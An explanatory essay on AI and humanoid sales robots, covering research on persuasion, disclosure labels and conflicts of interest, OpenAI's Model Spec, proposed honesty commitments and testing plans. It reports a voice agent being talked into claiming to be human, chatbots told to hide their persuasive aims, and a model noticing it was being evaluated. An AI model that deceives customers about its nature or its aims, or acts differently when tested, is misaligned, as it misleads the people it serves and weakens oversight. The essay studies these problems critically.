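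A robot can also deceive people without a profit motive, if someone gives it a reason that sounds considerate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* describes how testers from the magazine *WIRED* talked Bland AI's voice agent into claiming to be human. In a mock call from a dermatology office, they suggested that a patient called Jessica might be uncomfortable talking to AI, and the agent replied that she "won't even know she's talking to an AI agent". When the testers asked it to think about its ethical standards, it reversed its position and agreed that it shouldn't go along with whatever a customer asked.

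Voice agents have changed a great deal since that test in 2024, so the test is a poor guide to how often a current one would claim to be human. But a shop could give its android a similar reason to do so without meaning any harm, for instance by telling it to put nervous customers at ease.

### How persuasive is the machine?

The two most informative studies of AI persuasion in 2026 seem to point in opposite directions. Neither tested robots, and neither sold anything.

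Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared language models with expert human persuaders. In typed conversations about British policy, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, AI moved people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did. The debaters included four world champions and had prepared in advance. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, while professional fundraisers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years increased it by about 7 pence.

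The AI's advantage came from the speed and length of its replies, so a talking robot in a shop would probably lose much of it unless the robot also had a screen to show text on. The AI's average reply ran to 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to type 54. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than debaters who had trained against it. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, a robot would talk no faster than a human clerk and would need about two minutes to get through a 294-word reply. Most of ASD's customers would have left by then.

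Another finding, which applies more easily to robot sellers, is that the number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how much people changed their views than the number of accurate claims. People were also very bad at telling which conversation partners had invented claims. A robot that makes eight factual claims about a coating may therefore convince a customer even if two of them are false, and she probably won't suspect it.

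Velez and colleagues tested how well a chatbot could persuade people during ordinary use. For eight weeks, a chatbot quietly argued against some participants' views on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued the point.

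Much of the difference came from lack of opportunity. The hidden persuader raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to influence never heard its argument. A robot that sells pans doesn't have this problem, because every customer who talks to it is already talking about pans. Its situation is closer to the open conversation, or to the bookshop experiment, where even covert promotion worked well.

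Opportunity was only part of the explanation, because even people who did hear the hidden argument were persuaded much less than those in the open conversation. This may be because the chatbot spent a median of 54 words on the hidden argument, compared with 212 in the open conversation. A passing remark that a certain brand is nice may therefore have very little effect. Speaking 212 words takes nearly a minute and a half, so a robot could fit an argument of that length into one of ASD's conversations only if the customer said almost nothing.

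Participants with the hidden persuader were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. This should worry a baker who depends on regular customers, but it is less of a deterrent to a car dealer, whose customers may not buy again for ten years.

The effects in the first study also faded. About ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. The effect on donations disappeared within five months. This is a problem for a charity that wants lifelong supporters, but it may not matter to a shop if the customer stays happy with the purchase until the return period ends.

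An AI can be persuasive in conversation and still fail to run a successful business. In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* let AI models run fifteen real online businesses, which made twelve sales between them and all lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the models as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon and notes that the rules didn't let them contact strangers. Unlike a robot at the door of a shop, they mostly lacked people to persuade.

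### Are human sellers any better?

Human sellers also flatter, sulk and invent deadlines. In Hartzog's dance studio example, salesmen refused to let customers leave until they signed, which took no camera or language model. A clerk on commission has a personal reason to push the expensive pan, whereas a robot has no financial needs and favours a brand only if somebody has instructed or trained it to. The question is therefore both whether a robot manipulates customers and whether it does so more than the person it replaces.

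A robot may well put milder direct pressure on customers than a human seller does, since people resist its nagging better. A customer who would buy a pan to avoid disappointing a helpful young man can probably walk away from a robot easily. A trader can also tell every robot to stop after one refusal and check that it does, and a robot never gets tired or desperate at the end of the month. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that experienced salespeople, whom they didn't test, may do better against AI than debaters and fundraisers did.

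Some customers may prefer a robot for embarrassing purchases. Someone who needs a cream for piles might rather buy it from one of Galbot's pharmacy robots than from someone she knows. On average, people reveal about as much to machines as to humans, according to Zhou and colleagues, but an average over many subjects could easily hide a preference for machines on the few embarrassing ones. If the robot keeps a recording or a remote operator is listening, though, the customer has told more people about her problem than she would have at the counter.

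The comparison looks worse for robots when the influence doesn't depend on pressure. Most of the readers in the bookshop experiment never noticed that a machine was steering them. One line in the instructions can make a hundred robots quietly disparage every rival brand the next morning, whereas a human clerk who does this can mislead only the customers he meets, and some of his colleagues will refuse to join in.

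## Does telling customers that they face a machine protect them?

Legislators who require identity disclosure assume that people who know they are dealing with a machine will adjust how much they trust it. Experiments give this assumption little support. Learning that a caller is a machine can make people refuse an offer they would have accepted from a person, but it rarely makes them harder to persuade once they are talking to it. Telling people what the machine is meant to achieve looks more promising. In one large experiment, this halved a chatbot's influence, though "Sponsored" labels in an online bookshop did much less.

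### A sales call from a machine

The best-known evidence comes from a field experiment, analysed in *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a telephone sales call from either a human worker or a chatbot. They were customers of a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, and the calls offered loan renewals, according to Tannenbaum's *Selling in the Wild* (2026). Some customers learned at the start that the caller was a chatbot, others learned it later, and others never did.

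When customers didn't know they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When they were told at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. At that rate, if 20 customers in 100 would otherwise have bought, only about four would still buy. Customers who knew were curt with the chatbot and ended the call sooner because they thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic than a person.

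It is doubtful that this drop protected anyone. The calls were highly structured, and the chatbot sold as well as skilled staff, so customers seem to have reacted to the label rather than the offer. A disclosure that protected customers would deter only those for whom the loan was a bad idea, and a count of purchases can't show whether that happened. Some who refused may well have been better off without the loan, but only by luck, since the disclosure contained no information about it.

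Customers can defend themselves by declining to spend time on automated calls, which might be a reasonable choice because companies can make these calls very cheaply. Machines also don't always match skilled staff. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, found that AI callers were much worse than humans at getting people to repay overdue loans. A year later, borrowers first called by the AI had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those called only by humans.

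### The same partner under two names

An experiment gives clearer evidence of prejudice because it separated what people believed about their partner from what the partner was. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate, and each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Half the participants played with a human and half with a bot. The researchers told about half of each group the truth about their partner and told the rest the opposite.

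People cooperated less with a partner they believed to be a bot, even when the partner was human. The bot was better than humans at sustaining cooperation, but telling people it was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points and eliminated that advantage. The gap lasted through all 50 rounds, so experience with a cooperative bot didn't remove the prejudice. The researchers told another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot as a human, but this advice made essentially no difference.

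The suspicion probably cost the players money, since those who cooperated more with the bot also earned more. A shop is different, because the seller can gain from a customer's mistake. Someone who trusts a robot less than she would trust a clerk may pass up a good pan or avoid a bad one, and the game can't show which is more common.

### Now that people are used to AI

Luo and colleagues found that disclosure reduced sales less among customers who already had experience with AI. Far more people have that experience now, so the 80% drop may be out of date.

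In the newest sales figures, website visitors who wrote to a self-declared AI were about as likely to buy, book or become a sales lead as those who wrote to a human. The figures come from Tannenbaum's trial, which ran on live shopping, travel and service websites from May to September 2026. On 20 sites with staffed chat, some visitors got human staff and others got a sales agent that introduced itself as "an AI shopping assistant". The rates were 11.26% for visitors who wrote to the AI and 11.20% for those who wrote to a human.

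Unlike in the telephone experiment, every visitor who met the AI in this trial saw the disclosure, so the AI might have sold more without it. The visitors had also chosen to start a conversation, whereas the loan customers had answered a call from a stranger. Tannenbaum founded the company that sells the agent and does not claim that the statistics were independently reviewed. Still, the trial suggests that an AI can disclose that it is a machine and sell about as well as the staff.

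The loss of trust seems harder to prevent when people admit to using AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people or firms that admitted to using AI were consistently trusted less than those that didn't. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that in these experiments, students' trust in a professor who used AI for grading fell by 16%, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%. Even frequent users of AI reacted this way, and adding that a human had checked the work didn't help.

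These experiments are about people who hand their work to a machine, so they apply better to a clerk who reads out advice from a tablet than to a robot. They may not apply to every human either, since *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news writing, found that not all AI disclosures lower readers' trust. In the experiments, trust fell further when somebody else revealed the use of AI than when the user disclosed it. If the same holds for a robot's hidden operator, a shop would do better to disclose the operator than to let somebody else reveal it.

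### Labels and persuasion

A customer who has stopped to talk to a robot is already past the point where most of the loan customers gave up. Disclosure then matters if knowing that she faces a machine changes how much its arguments sway her. Several studies have tested this with text, mostly on political opinions.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed each of 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers labelled the message as the work of an expert AI or a human policy expert, or left it unlabelled. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by only 0.11 points compared with no label.

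Without a label, 39% of people thought that a human had written the message, 31% thought it was AI and the rest were unsure. Those who saw the label learned who the author was but were persuaded just as much. Older people were a partial exception, responding about three points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. Gallegos and colleagues point out that the messages relied on evidence and logic, which may persuade people regardless of the author. A label might reduce persuasion more when a robot sells by charm.

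*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared identity disclosure with something closer to interest disclosure. In the last week of July 2026, 1,500 British adults each talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It had instructions to persuade with facts and to hide that it was trying to persuade. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. A third group saw the label and a card that quoted the instructions, including the position the chatbot would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

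| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label was useless here because 98% to 99% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI anyway. Nearly 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. The instructions, however, told people something new. Those who read them argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative, thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot, and supported stronger penalties against it.

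The chatbot still moved them by 6.3 points, and the experiment can't show which part of the card caused the effect. People may have reacted mainly to the order to hide the goal, which an honest shop wouldn't give. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose issues on which earlier participants had been easy to persuade, and they warn that the effect may weaken as people get used to such cards.

Warnings don't always work even when they describe what the machine does. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that took their side. A banner saying that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it a little less and think it less objective. But they came away about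 as convinced that they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. (The study can't exclude a small effect on how right people felt.)

This result is a reason to be wary of sales patter, because a customer who hears that a robot flatters everyone may think less of the robot and still enjoy being told that she has good taste.

### "Sponsored" in the bookshop

Of these tests, the e-book experiment is closest to the case of a robot that favours a brand. A warning and "Sponsored" labels had no significant effect on what people chose. Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled version about three weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants, which makes the comparison slightly weaker than a simultaneous one. The warning and labels could well have reduced the chatbots' influence by a few points, but most of it clearly remained.

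The labels showed people which books someone was promoting, but not that the chatbot would disparage the others. After the researchers explained the whole experiment, people who had seen the labels no longer wanted their books about as often as those whom a chatbot had steered without labels. They seem to have learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels. In some conversations the chatbot presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, so a trader would also need to check what its robot says about the label.

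That may be why a card with the chatbot's instructions worked better than a "Sponsored" label. But the two experiments differ in other ways. A reader who wants a decent novel may not care that someone is promoting it, whereas a person with an opinion on a policy has that opinion to defend.

People may care more when money is at stake. According to Tannenbaum's *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (2026), Matthew Farmer and R. Dustin Harding found that clear signs of a profit motive can reduce what people will pay for a product that an AI recommends, relative to one that a human recommends. This fits the idea that customers react to a seller's interests once they notice them, but it doesn't show whether they react by the right amount.

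### When advisers admit a conflict of interest

Economists have studied that problem with human advisers. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of jars of coins with help from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. According to payment details quoted by Decision Science News, estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate.

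Some estimators learned about this conflict of interest and some didn't. AcaWiki's *The Dirt on Coming Clean* reports that those who knew guessed higher than those who didn't, though they might be expected to guess lower to correct for the exaggeration.

Cain and colleagues explain this with two effects. Estimators who know about the conflict discount the advice, but not by enough. Advisers also exaggerate more, both because they feel morally licensed to once the estimator has been warned and because they want to offset the discount they expect.

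Disclosure can leave the estimator worse off, as an invented example shows. Suppose a jar holds $20. Without disclosure, the adviser says $24 and the estimator believes it, so her estimate is $4 too high. With disclosure, the adviser says $30 and she takes off $3, so her estimate is $7 too high. Disclosure helps her only if it increases her discount by more than it increases the adviser's exaggeration.

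Cain and colleagues didn't think that disclosure always harms the people who get advice. Later work shows that it can help when advisers are able to avoid a conflict of interest, which the advisers in Cain's study couldn't do. In three experiments by Sah and Loewenstein, disclosure led advisers to reject such conflicts so that they could truthfully say they had none.

Disclosure laws have had mixed results. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reviews studies of laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public. After Massachusetts passed such a law, doctors prescribed fewer branded antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, but also fewer generic ones. A 2012 federal law hardly changed the average payment, and companies paid more money to fewer doctors.

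### A robot that admits its instructions

Disclosing that a robot has been told to favour a brand could ease the consciences of the people who instruct it, although the robot itself has no conscience. A manager who has put up a sign saying "This robot promotes Brand A" may feel freer to have it disparage Brand B.

A robot can learn to exaggerate to make up for a customer's discounting of its claims, even if no person tells it to. If a developer trains the robot on code scans or sales, and customers who hear a disclosure become harder to convince, the training will reward whatever wins them back. The bot in the prisoner's dilemma adapted in a similar way. It learned from its partners' behaviour, and when people knew what it was and cooperated less, it came to expect less cooperation and became less likely to seek it. The chatbots in the bookshop weren't learning from sales, and they promoted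 books in nearly the same way with or without the labels. A disclosure is therefore safer on a robot with fixed instructions than on one its developer keeps tuning for sales.

Sah and Loewenstein's work gives a better reason to require interest disclosure. A shop can avoid this conflict because it chooses whether to give the robot a favourite brand. If the robot had to say "The shop has told me to recommend this brand", some shops would presumably drop the instruction so that it could say "I have no favourite brand" instead. Customers would then benefit even if they were bad at judging how much to discount advice after a disclosure. A shop that sells only its own pans can't avoid the conflict, but its customers can guess that the robot will recommend those pans.

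### What carries over to a visible machine

Like the people in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, most customers of a humanoid robot know what they are talking to before anyone tells them. A sighted customer who hears "I'm an AI-powered assistant" from a jointed plastic robot will probably trust it neither more nor less, because any prejudice she has against machines took effect when she saw it. The notice therefore gives most customers almost no protection, though it also does little harm to an honest trader.

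The telephone experiment is more relevant to an android, whose customers may not know that it is a machine. Early disclosure could reduce its sales, although shoppers might also find a lifelike robot more interesting than a clerk. Luo and colleagues found that later disclosure reduced sales less, which gives a trader a reason to delay. Late disclosure is also the least useful to customers, who may already have decided whether to buy.

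Telling customers that a person may answer through the robot could have the opposite effect to telling them they face a machine. People playing the prisoner's dilemma cooperated more when they thought their partner was human, so a customer might follow the robot's advice more readily if she thought a person could be behind it. She might also not mention her debts. It isn't obvious whether the shop's greater influence or its loss of information would matter more to her.

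None of these experiments involved a robot, and none told people about an operator or a camera. The Osaka bakery with the hidden operators put up a notice about filming, but the trial measured sales and behaviour and did not test the notice's effect.

### A trial that could settle it

A trial in real shops could answer most of these questions. Suppose a chain that stocks several brands of pan puts the same humanoid in 20 shops. Each morning, a computer picks at random which brand the robot will favour, so the favoured pans are no better on average than the rest. An operator really does answer hard questions and a camera really does record, so that everything the robot says about them is true. Where the law allows it, the robot starts each conversation in one of these ways:

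- It says nothing about itself.
- "I'm an AI-powered assistant."
- "I'm an AI-powered assistant, and the shop has told me to recommend Brand A."
- "I'm an AI-powered assistant. A colleague can hear you and may answer through me."
- "I'm an AI-powered assistant, and my camera is recording you."

The computer would change the opening every hour, not with every customer, because people in a shop overhear each other.

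To tell protection from prejudice, the researchers need to know whether the recommended pan suits the customer. Before she meets the robot, she could fill in a short form about her hob, household and budget, in exchange for a voucher towards a pan. An independent cook would then judge which pans suit her. These invented results show what to look for:

| | Buys the recommended pan when it suits her | Buys it when it doesn't |
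|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 40% | 40% |
| A disclosure that protects | 38% | 15% |
| A disclosure that only puts people off | 20% | 20% |

Counting only sales would show a large drop in both of the lower rows, with no way to distinguish them. The trial would need roughly 700 shoppers in each of four groups (with and without the disclosure, and with a suitable or an unsuitable pan) to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between the two columns. That is about 2,800 shoppers for each opening compared with silence, and somewhat more because shoppers who come in during the same hour may behave alike. The unsuitable pans should be only mildly unsuitable, and everyone should get a full explanation and the offer of a refund on the way out. The number who return their pans would also be a useful result.

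When testing disclosures about the operator and the camera, what customers reveal matters more than what they buy. The researchers could count how often customers mention money, health or family, and ask them at the exit whether they thought anyone had been listening. If hearing "I'm an AI-powered assistant" made more customers certain that nobody was listening, the standard notice would mislead the people it is meant to inform. A few of the shops should continue the trial for several months, since customers who hear the same sentence every week may stop noticing it.

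## What should a robot seller commit to, and how could that be checked?

Shops that install robots this year have to decide what their robots will tell customers before the results of such a trial are available. Published rules offer them limited help. British researchers wrote principles for honest robots in 2010, but these have no legal force. OpenAI publishes detailed rules for its language models, but they let a business turn off part of a model's honesty. Sellers therefore need their own commitments, and eight short ones would cover most of what a customer could be wrong about.

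### Principles written for robots

At a retreat held by two British research councils in September 2010, people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences drew up five rules for robotics. Boden, Bryson and colleagues explain in *Principles of Robotics* (2016) that the rules are for the people who design, sell and use robots. The group regarded a robot as a tool, which can't be responsible for anything.

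One rule is that designers shouldn't make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". The group was thinking of a toy robot whose owner has grown attached to it. The manufacturer could then claim that the toy has needs or desires, and charge the family for meeting them. Hartzog's coughing vacuum cleaner is another example of this tactic.

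In its commentary, the group went beyond identity disclosure. It wanted people who deal with a robot to have some way of learning its true nature, and perhaps also what its manufacturer intended it to do. The group called this lifting the curtain, after *The Wizard of Oz*. For the imaginary pan seller, this would mean disclosing that it is a machine for selling pans, preferably of one brand. But the rule's wording protects only "vulnerable users", so a trader could argue that it doesn't cover an ordinary adult buying a wok. The group found this rule the hardest to word and left open how to put it into practice.

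The principles have less authority than their wide influence suggests. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that nobody had asked the group for a document, and that the academics wanted something to show for their time. A British standard on robot ethics, BS 8611, has since incorporated them. In 2021, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. It sets testable levels of transparency for different groups, such as users and accident investigators, which is more practical than a general demand for openness.

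### Rules written for language models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public rulebook for the models behind ChatGPT. Other companies can build these models into their own products. The rulebook deals with software, but it would also apply to the speech of a robot that used one of them.

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models not to mislead people, either by making false statements or by withholding something that would materially change their understanding. Hiding an instruction to favour one brand of pan would seem to count as withholding. But this rule was a default that a business could override with an explicit instruction. In OpenAI's example, a company tells a bot called Fred to hide that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, Fred may reply that it isn't sure and is just a bot. OpenAI also said that a company that uses its models to mislead people may be breaking its usage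 policies, so it relied on the company to behave well where the model might not.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that requiring an explicit instruction keeps any departure from the truth transparent. That works when the user gives the instruction, but in a shop the trader gives it and the customer never sees it. OpenAI also expected businesses with overly restrictive rules to lose out to competitors, but customers can't stop buying from a shop over an instruction they don't know about.

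The 2025 version also ranked ways of handling confidential information, from best to worst: refusing to answer, leaving something out, lying outright, and revealing the information. Models were not to lie to protect an instruction unless somebody had explicitly marked it as confidential. So if a trader wrote "confidential" beside its instruction to favour a brand, the model could end up denying that the instruction existed.

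In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are still defaults that businesses and users can change. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the system for ranking instructions essentially unchanged. However, the new version puts more emphasis on the law when it explains the purpose of its fixed rules. A trader's instruction to hide that an android is a machine should therefore fail wherever the law requires disclosure, though it might succeed elsewhere.

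The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec also barred businesses from presenting the AI as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda, though they could give it a specialised role, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*. The pan seller, with its hidden favourite, would seem to break that rule. A business that broke OpenAI's policies could lose access to the models.

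Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model, Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Good character might help a robot with questions that no rule anticipates, but checking whether a robot has broken a rule is easier than checking whether it has good character.

Neither company's document applies to Chery's Mornine, which runs on other models. Where one does apply, it barely covers cameras or remote operators because it describes the model rather than the whole product, as OpenAI notes of the Spec.

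### How human may a seller seem?

In Babel and colleagues' framework, a humanoid starts at level 1 of anthropomorphic deception because its body already suggests a human, and what it says can raise the level. In one of their examples, a small Nao robot tries to influence people who are guessing how many jelly beans are in a jar. The robot stays close to level 1 when it says its computer vision system has counted the beans, but approaches level 3 when it says "it would make me happy if you used my guess". The second appeal was much more persuasive.

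A correction can bring the level down. A robot vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" is at level 3, but it returns to level 1 if it adds that it is joking and can't love anything. This suggests that a workable standard for shops would let robots have a human-like body and voice but not claim to have a mind.

The word "I" is harder to deal with. Babel and colleagues count it as a claim to independent agency, which puts a robot at level 2 unless it reminds people what it is. Constant reminders would be tiresome in a sales conversation. It would be simpler for the robot to name the shop when it recommends something. If it said "The shop recommends this pan" instead of "I've picked this one for you", it would tell the customer whose recommendation it is without claiming any judgement of its own, and the sentence would be just as short. The robot could still say "I don't know", since few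 people would be misled by that "I".

Babel and colleagues also want informed consent at every level, through a conversation about the robot's aims, methods and risks. That is reasonable for a companion robot that someone will live with for years, but it would take up all of a typical visit to a robot in an ASD cookware shop. They call the framework a preliminary draft to help designers reflect, so a shop can use the levels without the consent procedure.

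An android could in principle stay at level 1 by telling people that it is a machine, but it would have to tell everyone who came near it. Visible joints show most people that a humanoid is a machine without it having to speak. A trader that wants to be honest should choose a robot with visible joints unless the artificial skin benefits customers.

### Eight commitments

The trader should make these commitments, since a robot can't promise anything. Each one concerns something that customers may be wrong about.

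1. The robot never denies being a machine. This protects customers who can't tell whether it is one, mainly people who meet an android and blind people who hear only a natural voice. A trader may object that some customers will walk away out of prejudice and miss a good pan. That could happen, but the commitment applies only when somebody asks, so it costs less than an announcement at the door. The robot can still have a name, a uniform and a cheerful character. It just has to drop the act when a customer sincerely wants to know.

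2. It says for whom it sells, and whether the shop has told it to favour a product. Customers can't discover this by looking. Human clerks push favoured brands without saying so, and a trader could fairly ask why a robot should be more candid. One answer is scale, because a single instruction can change what a hundred robots recommend. Another comes from Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics commentary on safety, robots as products, and responsibility*, who points out that robots replace responsible agents with machines that aren't responsible. A clerk whose manager tells him to push a bad pan may refuse, or quietly warn a customer. The robot removes that safeguard, and disclosure replaces a little of it. "Sponsored" labels did little for readers in the bookshop experiment, but a shop that dislikes the sentence can also get rid of it by dropping the instruction.

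3. It says when a person is listening or takes over. Customers otherwise assume that they are confiding in software. The announcements could become annoying if control changes hands every minute. The easiest remedy is to let customers hear the operator's own voice instead of disguising it, as the researchers in the Osaka bakery did. After one explanation, the change of voice would tell most customers who was speaking. A light on the robot's chest could do the same for deaf customers. Neither would reveal an operator who only listens, so the robot has to mention that possibility at the start.

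4. It says what it records. A full account of cameras, microphones, storage and training would take longer than choosing a pan, and few customers would listen to it. The robot should therefore say the most surprising part aloud, for example that it keeps video, and leave the details to a sign. The sign also needs to be at the entrance, since the camera films people who never speak to the robot. A trader that finds all this cumbersome can record less. If the robot deletes its video within seconds and keeps no audio, there is much less to explain.

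5. It feigns no feelings to close a sale. Customers may be wrong about what a robot can feel, and a sad robot makes it unpleasant to leave. But people like friendly machines, and human staff smile when they don't feel like it. The commitment leaves room for that, because it covers only feelings that seem to depend on what the customer buys. "Good morning" is fine, and so is a joke about woks, while a sigh when she puts the pan back is not. OpenAI drew a similar line in 2025, when it let its models answer "how are you?" naturally but ruled out white lies. The same commitment should cover feigned understanding, so a robot that missed what the customer said about her hob should ask again and not nod.

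6. It makes no claim about a product without grounds. The trader writes a fact sheet for each pan, and the robot gives figures, comparisons and safety claims only if they are on it. This will sometimes make the robot less helpful, and the great attraction of a language model is that it can answer questions nobody foresaw. It can still explain how to season a wok or what an induction hob is. When the sheet doesn't say how long a coating lasts, though, the robot should say that it doesn't know. OpenAI's 2025 rules also ranked giving no answer above giving a wrong one, and a confident wrong answer came last.

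7. It accepts a refusal. After a clear "no", the robot stops recommending things unless the customer asks, and moves out of her way. A robot that carries on is serving the shop while it behaves like her adviser, so this commitment helps to correct mistakes about whom it serves. Some people do refuse by reflex and would have liked to hear about a discount, but the shop can put the discount on a sign. The cost is probably small in any case, since adults soon stop complying with robots that merely insist.

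8. It doesn't sell to unaccompanied children. A young child may think that the robot is a friend, and so be wrong about both its feelings and whom it serves. The obvious difficulty is recognising a child without scanning faces, which would mean more data about the very people the commitment should protect. The robot could ask "Is a grown-up with you?" whenever it is unsure. It would annoy a few short adults. Children also have good reasons to buy things, so a child who asks for a bottle of water should get one. The robot just doesn't suggest a second bottle or a toy. This won't stop children from asking their parents for whatever the robot has praised, as they did in the bakery.

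The list leaves some matters to the law. It doesn't ban mood reading, for example, although a trader might decide against it if it had to tell customers that it was reading their faces for signs of hesitation.

### A conversation in the pan shop

Suppose a customer wants a frying pan for an induction hob. The shop earns more on Brand A and has told the robot to favour it. Brand A's pan costs €48 and has a two-year guarantee. Brand B's pan is the same size, costs €35 and has a three-year guarantee, but it is heavier. Both work on induction. The shop has switched off the robot's mood reader, and a colleague in another building can listen and speak.

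The robot begins, "I'm this shop's AI assistant. I'm filming and recording you, and a colleague may be listening." The customer describes her hob. The robot leads her to Brand A and says that the pan works on induction, then adds, "The shop has asked me to recommend this brand." The three disclosure sentences total 25 words. At 150 words a minute, they take ten seconds, about a ninth of a 90-second conversation.

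A customer asks the robot about a pan, "Is this one really better?" A good answer is "It's lighter. The one beside it is €13 cheaper and has a longer guarantee. I don't know which coating lasts longer." The robot could truthfully say that customers love the pan, but that would avoid the question. "It's the best pan we have" would be worse, because nobody has established that. The robot doesn't have to list the other pan's advantages to everyone who walks past. But this customer has asked for a comparison, and leaving out the price and the guarantee would give her a false picture.

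Suppose a robot recommends a product and the customer asks, "Are you paid to say that?" The robot should say, "I'm not paid, but the shop earns more if you buy this one." Answering only "No, I'm a robot" would be true, but it would lead her to think that no money was involved. If the product's maker had paid the shop for the recommendation, the robot would have to say that too. It can decline to say how much more the shop earns, because she needs to know that the incentive exists to judge the advice, and shops have an ordinary commercial reason to keep their margins private.

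If a customer asks whether the pan can go in the dishwasher and the fact sheet doesn't mention it, the robot says that it will ask a colleague. The colleague checks the label and answers in her own voice. The robot then says, "You're talking to the AI again." One reason for saying this is that a customer who was about to mention that money is tight this month may prefer not to tell an AI.

Finally she says, "No, thanks, I'll think about it." The robot knows that only two of the Brand A pans are left, but it doesn't mention this now. If a screen on the shelf shows the stock to everybody, she can read it there. The robot says "All right" and moves aside.

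In this conversation, the robot didn't mention the shop's margin in euros, the name of its language model or the lower price of the same pan across the street. An honest human clerk might also leave these out. But if Brand A's pan hadn't worked on an induction hob, the robot would have had to tell the customer, even if she had never asked about the pan's base, because she had already said what she needed. It also couldn't use a true statement to keep her from getting an answer she was asking for. These two limits are stricter than a ban on lying, but they don't require the robot to argue against its own shop.

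### Tests before the robot meets customers

A trader can test many of these commitments before any customer arrives by running the robot's software through simulated conversations. OpenAI does something similar with its own rules, the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for how well models follow those rules, using a small number of example situations to cover as many of them as possible. A shop's version could include customers who ask whether the robot is human, insist on a figure that isn't on the fact sheet, or refuse indirectly ("My husband would kill me").

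The instruction to favour a brand needs a different kind of test, because a single conversation can't show how much the instruction affects the robot's recommendations. Suppose a trader writes descriptions of 200 invented customers, and an independent cook judges that Brand A suits 120 of them. If the robot recommends Brand A to 110 of those 120 and to 5 of the other 80, it is using the instruction mainly to choose between suitable pans. If it recommends Brand A to 190 of the 200, the customers' answers about family and diet barely affect what it recommends. Repeating the test with Brand B as the favourite, and again with no favourite, would show how many recommendations depend on the instruction.

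Good results are encouraging but don't guarantee good behaviour in the shop. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models keep to their developers' published rules, reports that significant gaps remain. OpenAI gives several reasons for the gaps in its own models, including that training can't cover every situation real users produce, and that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in an unfamiliar setting. A shop robot may face such a setting when three children talk at once in a noisy room.

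A model may also notice that it is being tested, as one of Anthropic's models did in the vending machine simulation. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's new Spec has a fixed rule that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even if the task looks like an evaluation. That is the right aim, but OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. The trader should therefore include realistic conversations in its tests, and repeat the tests whenever the model, the instructions or the fact sheets change.

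### Test customers

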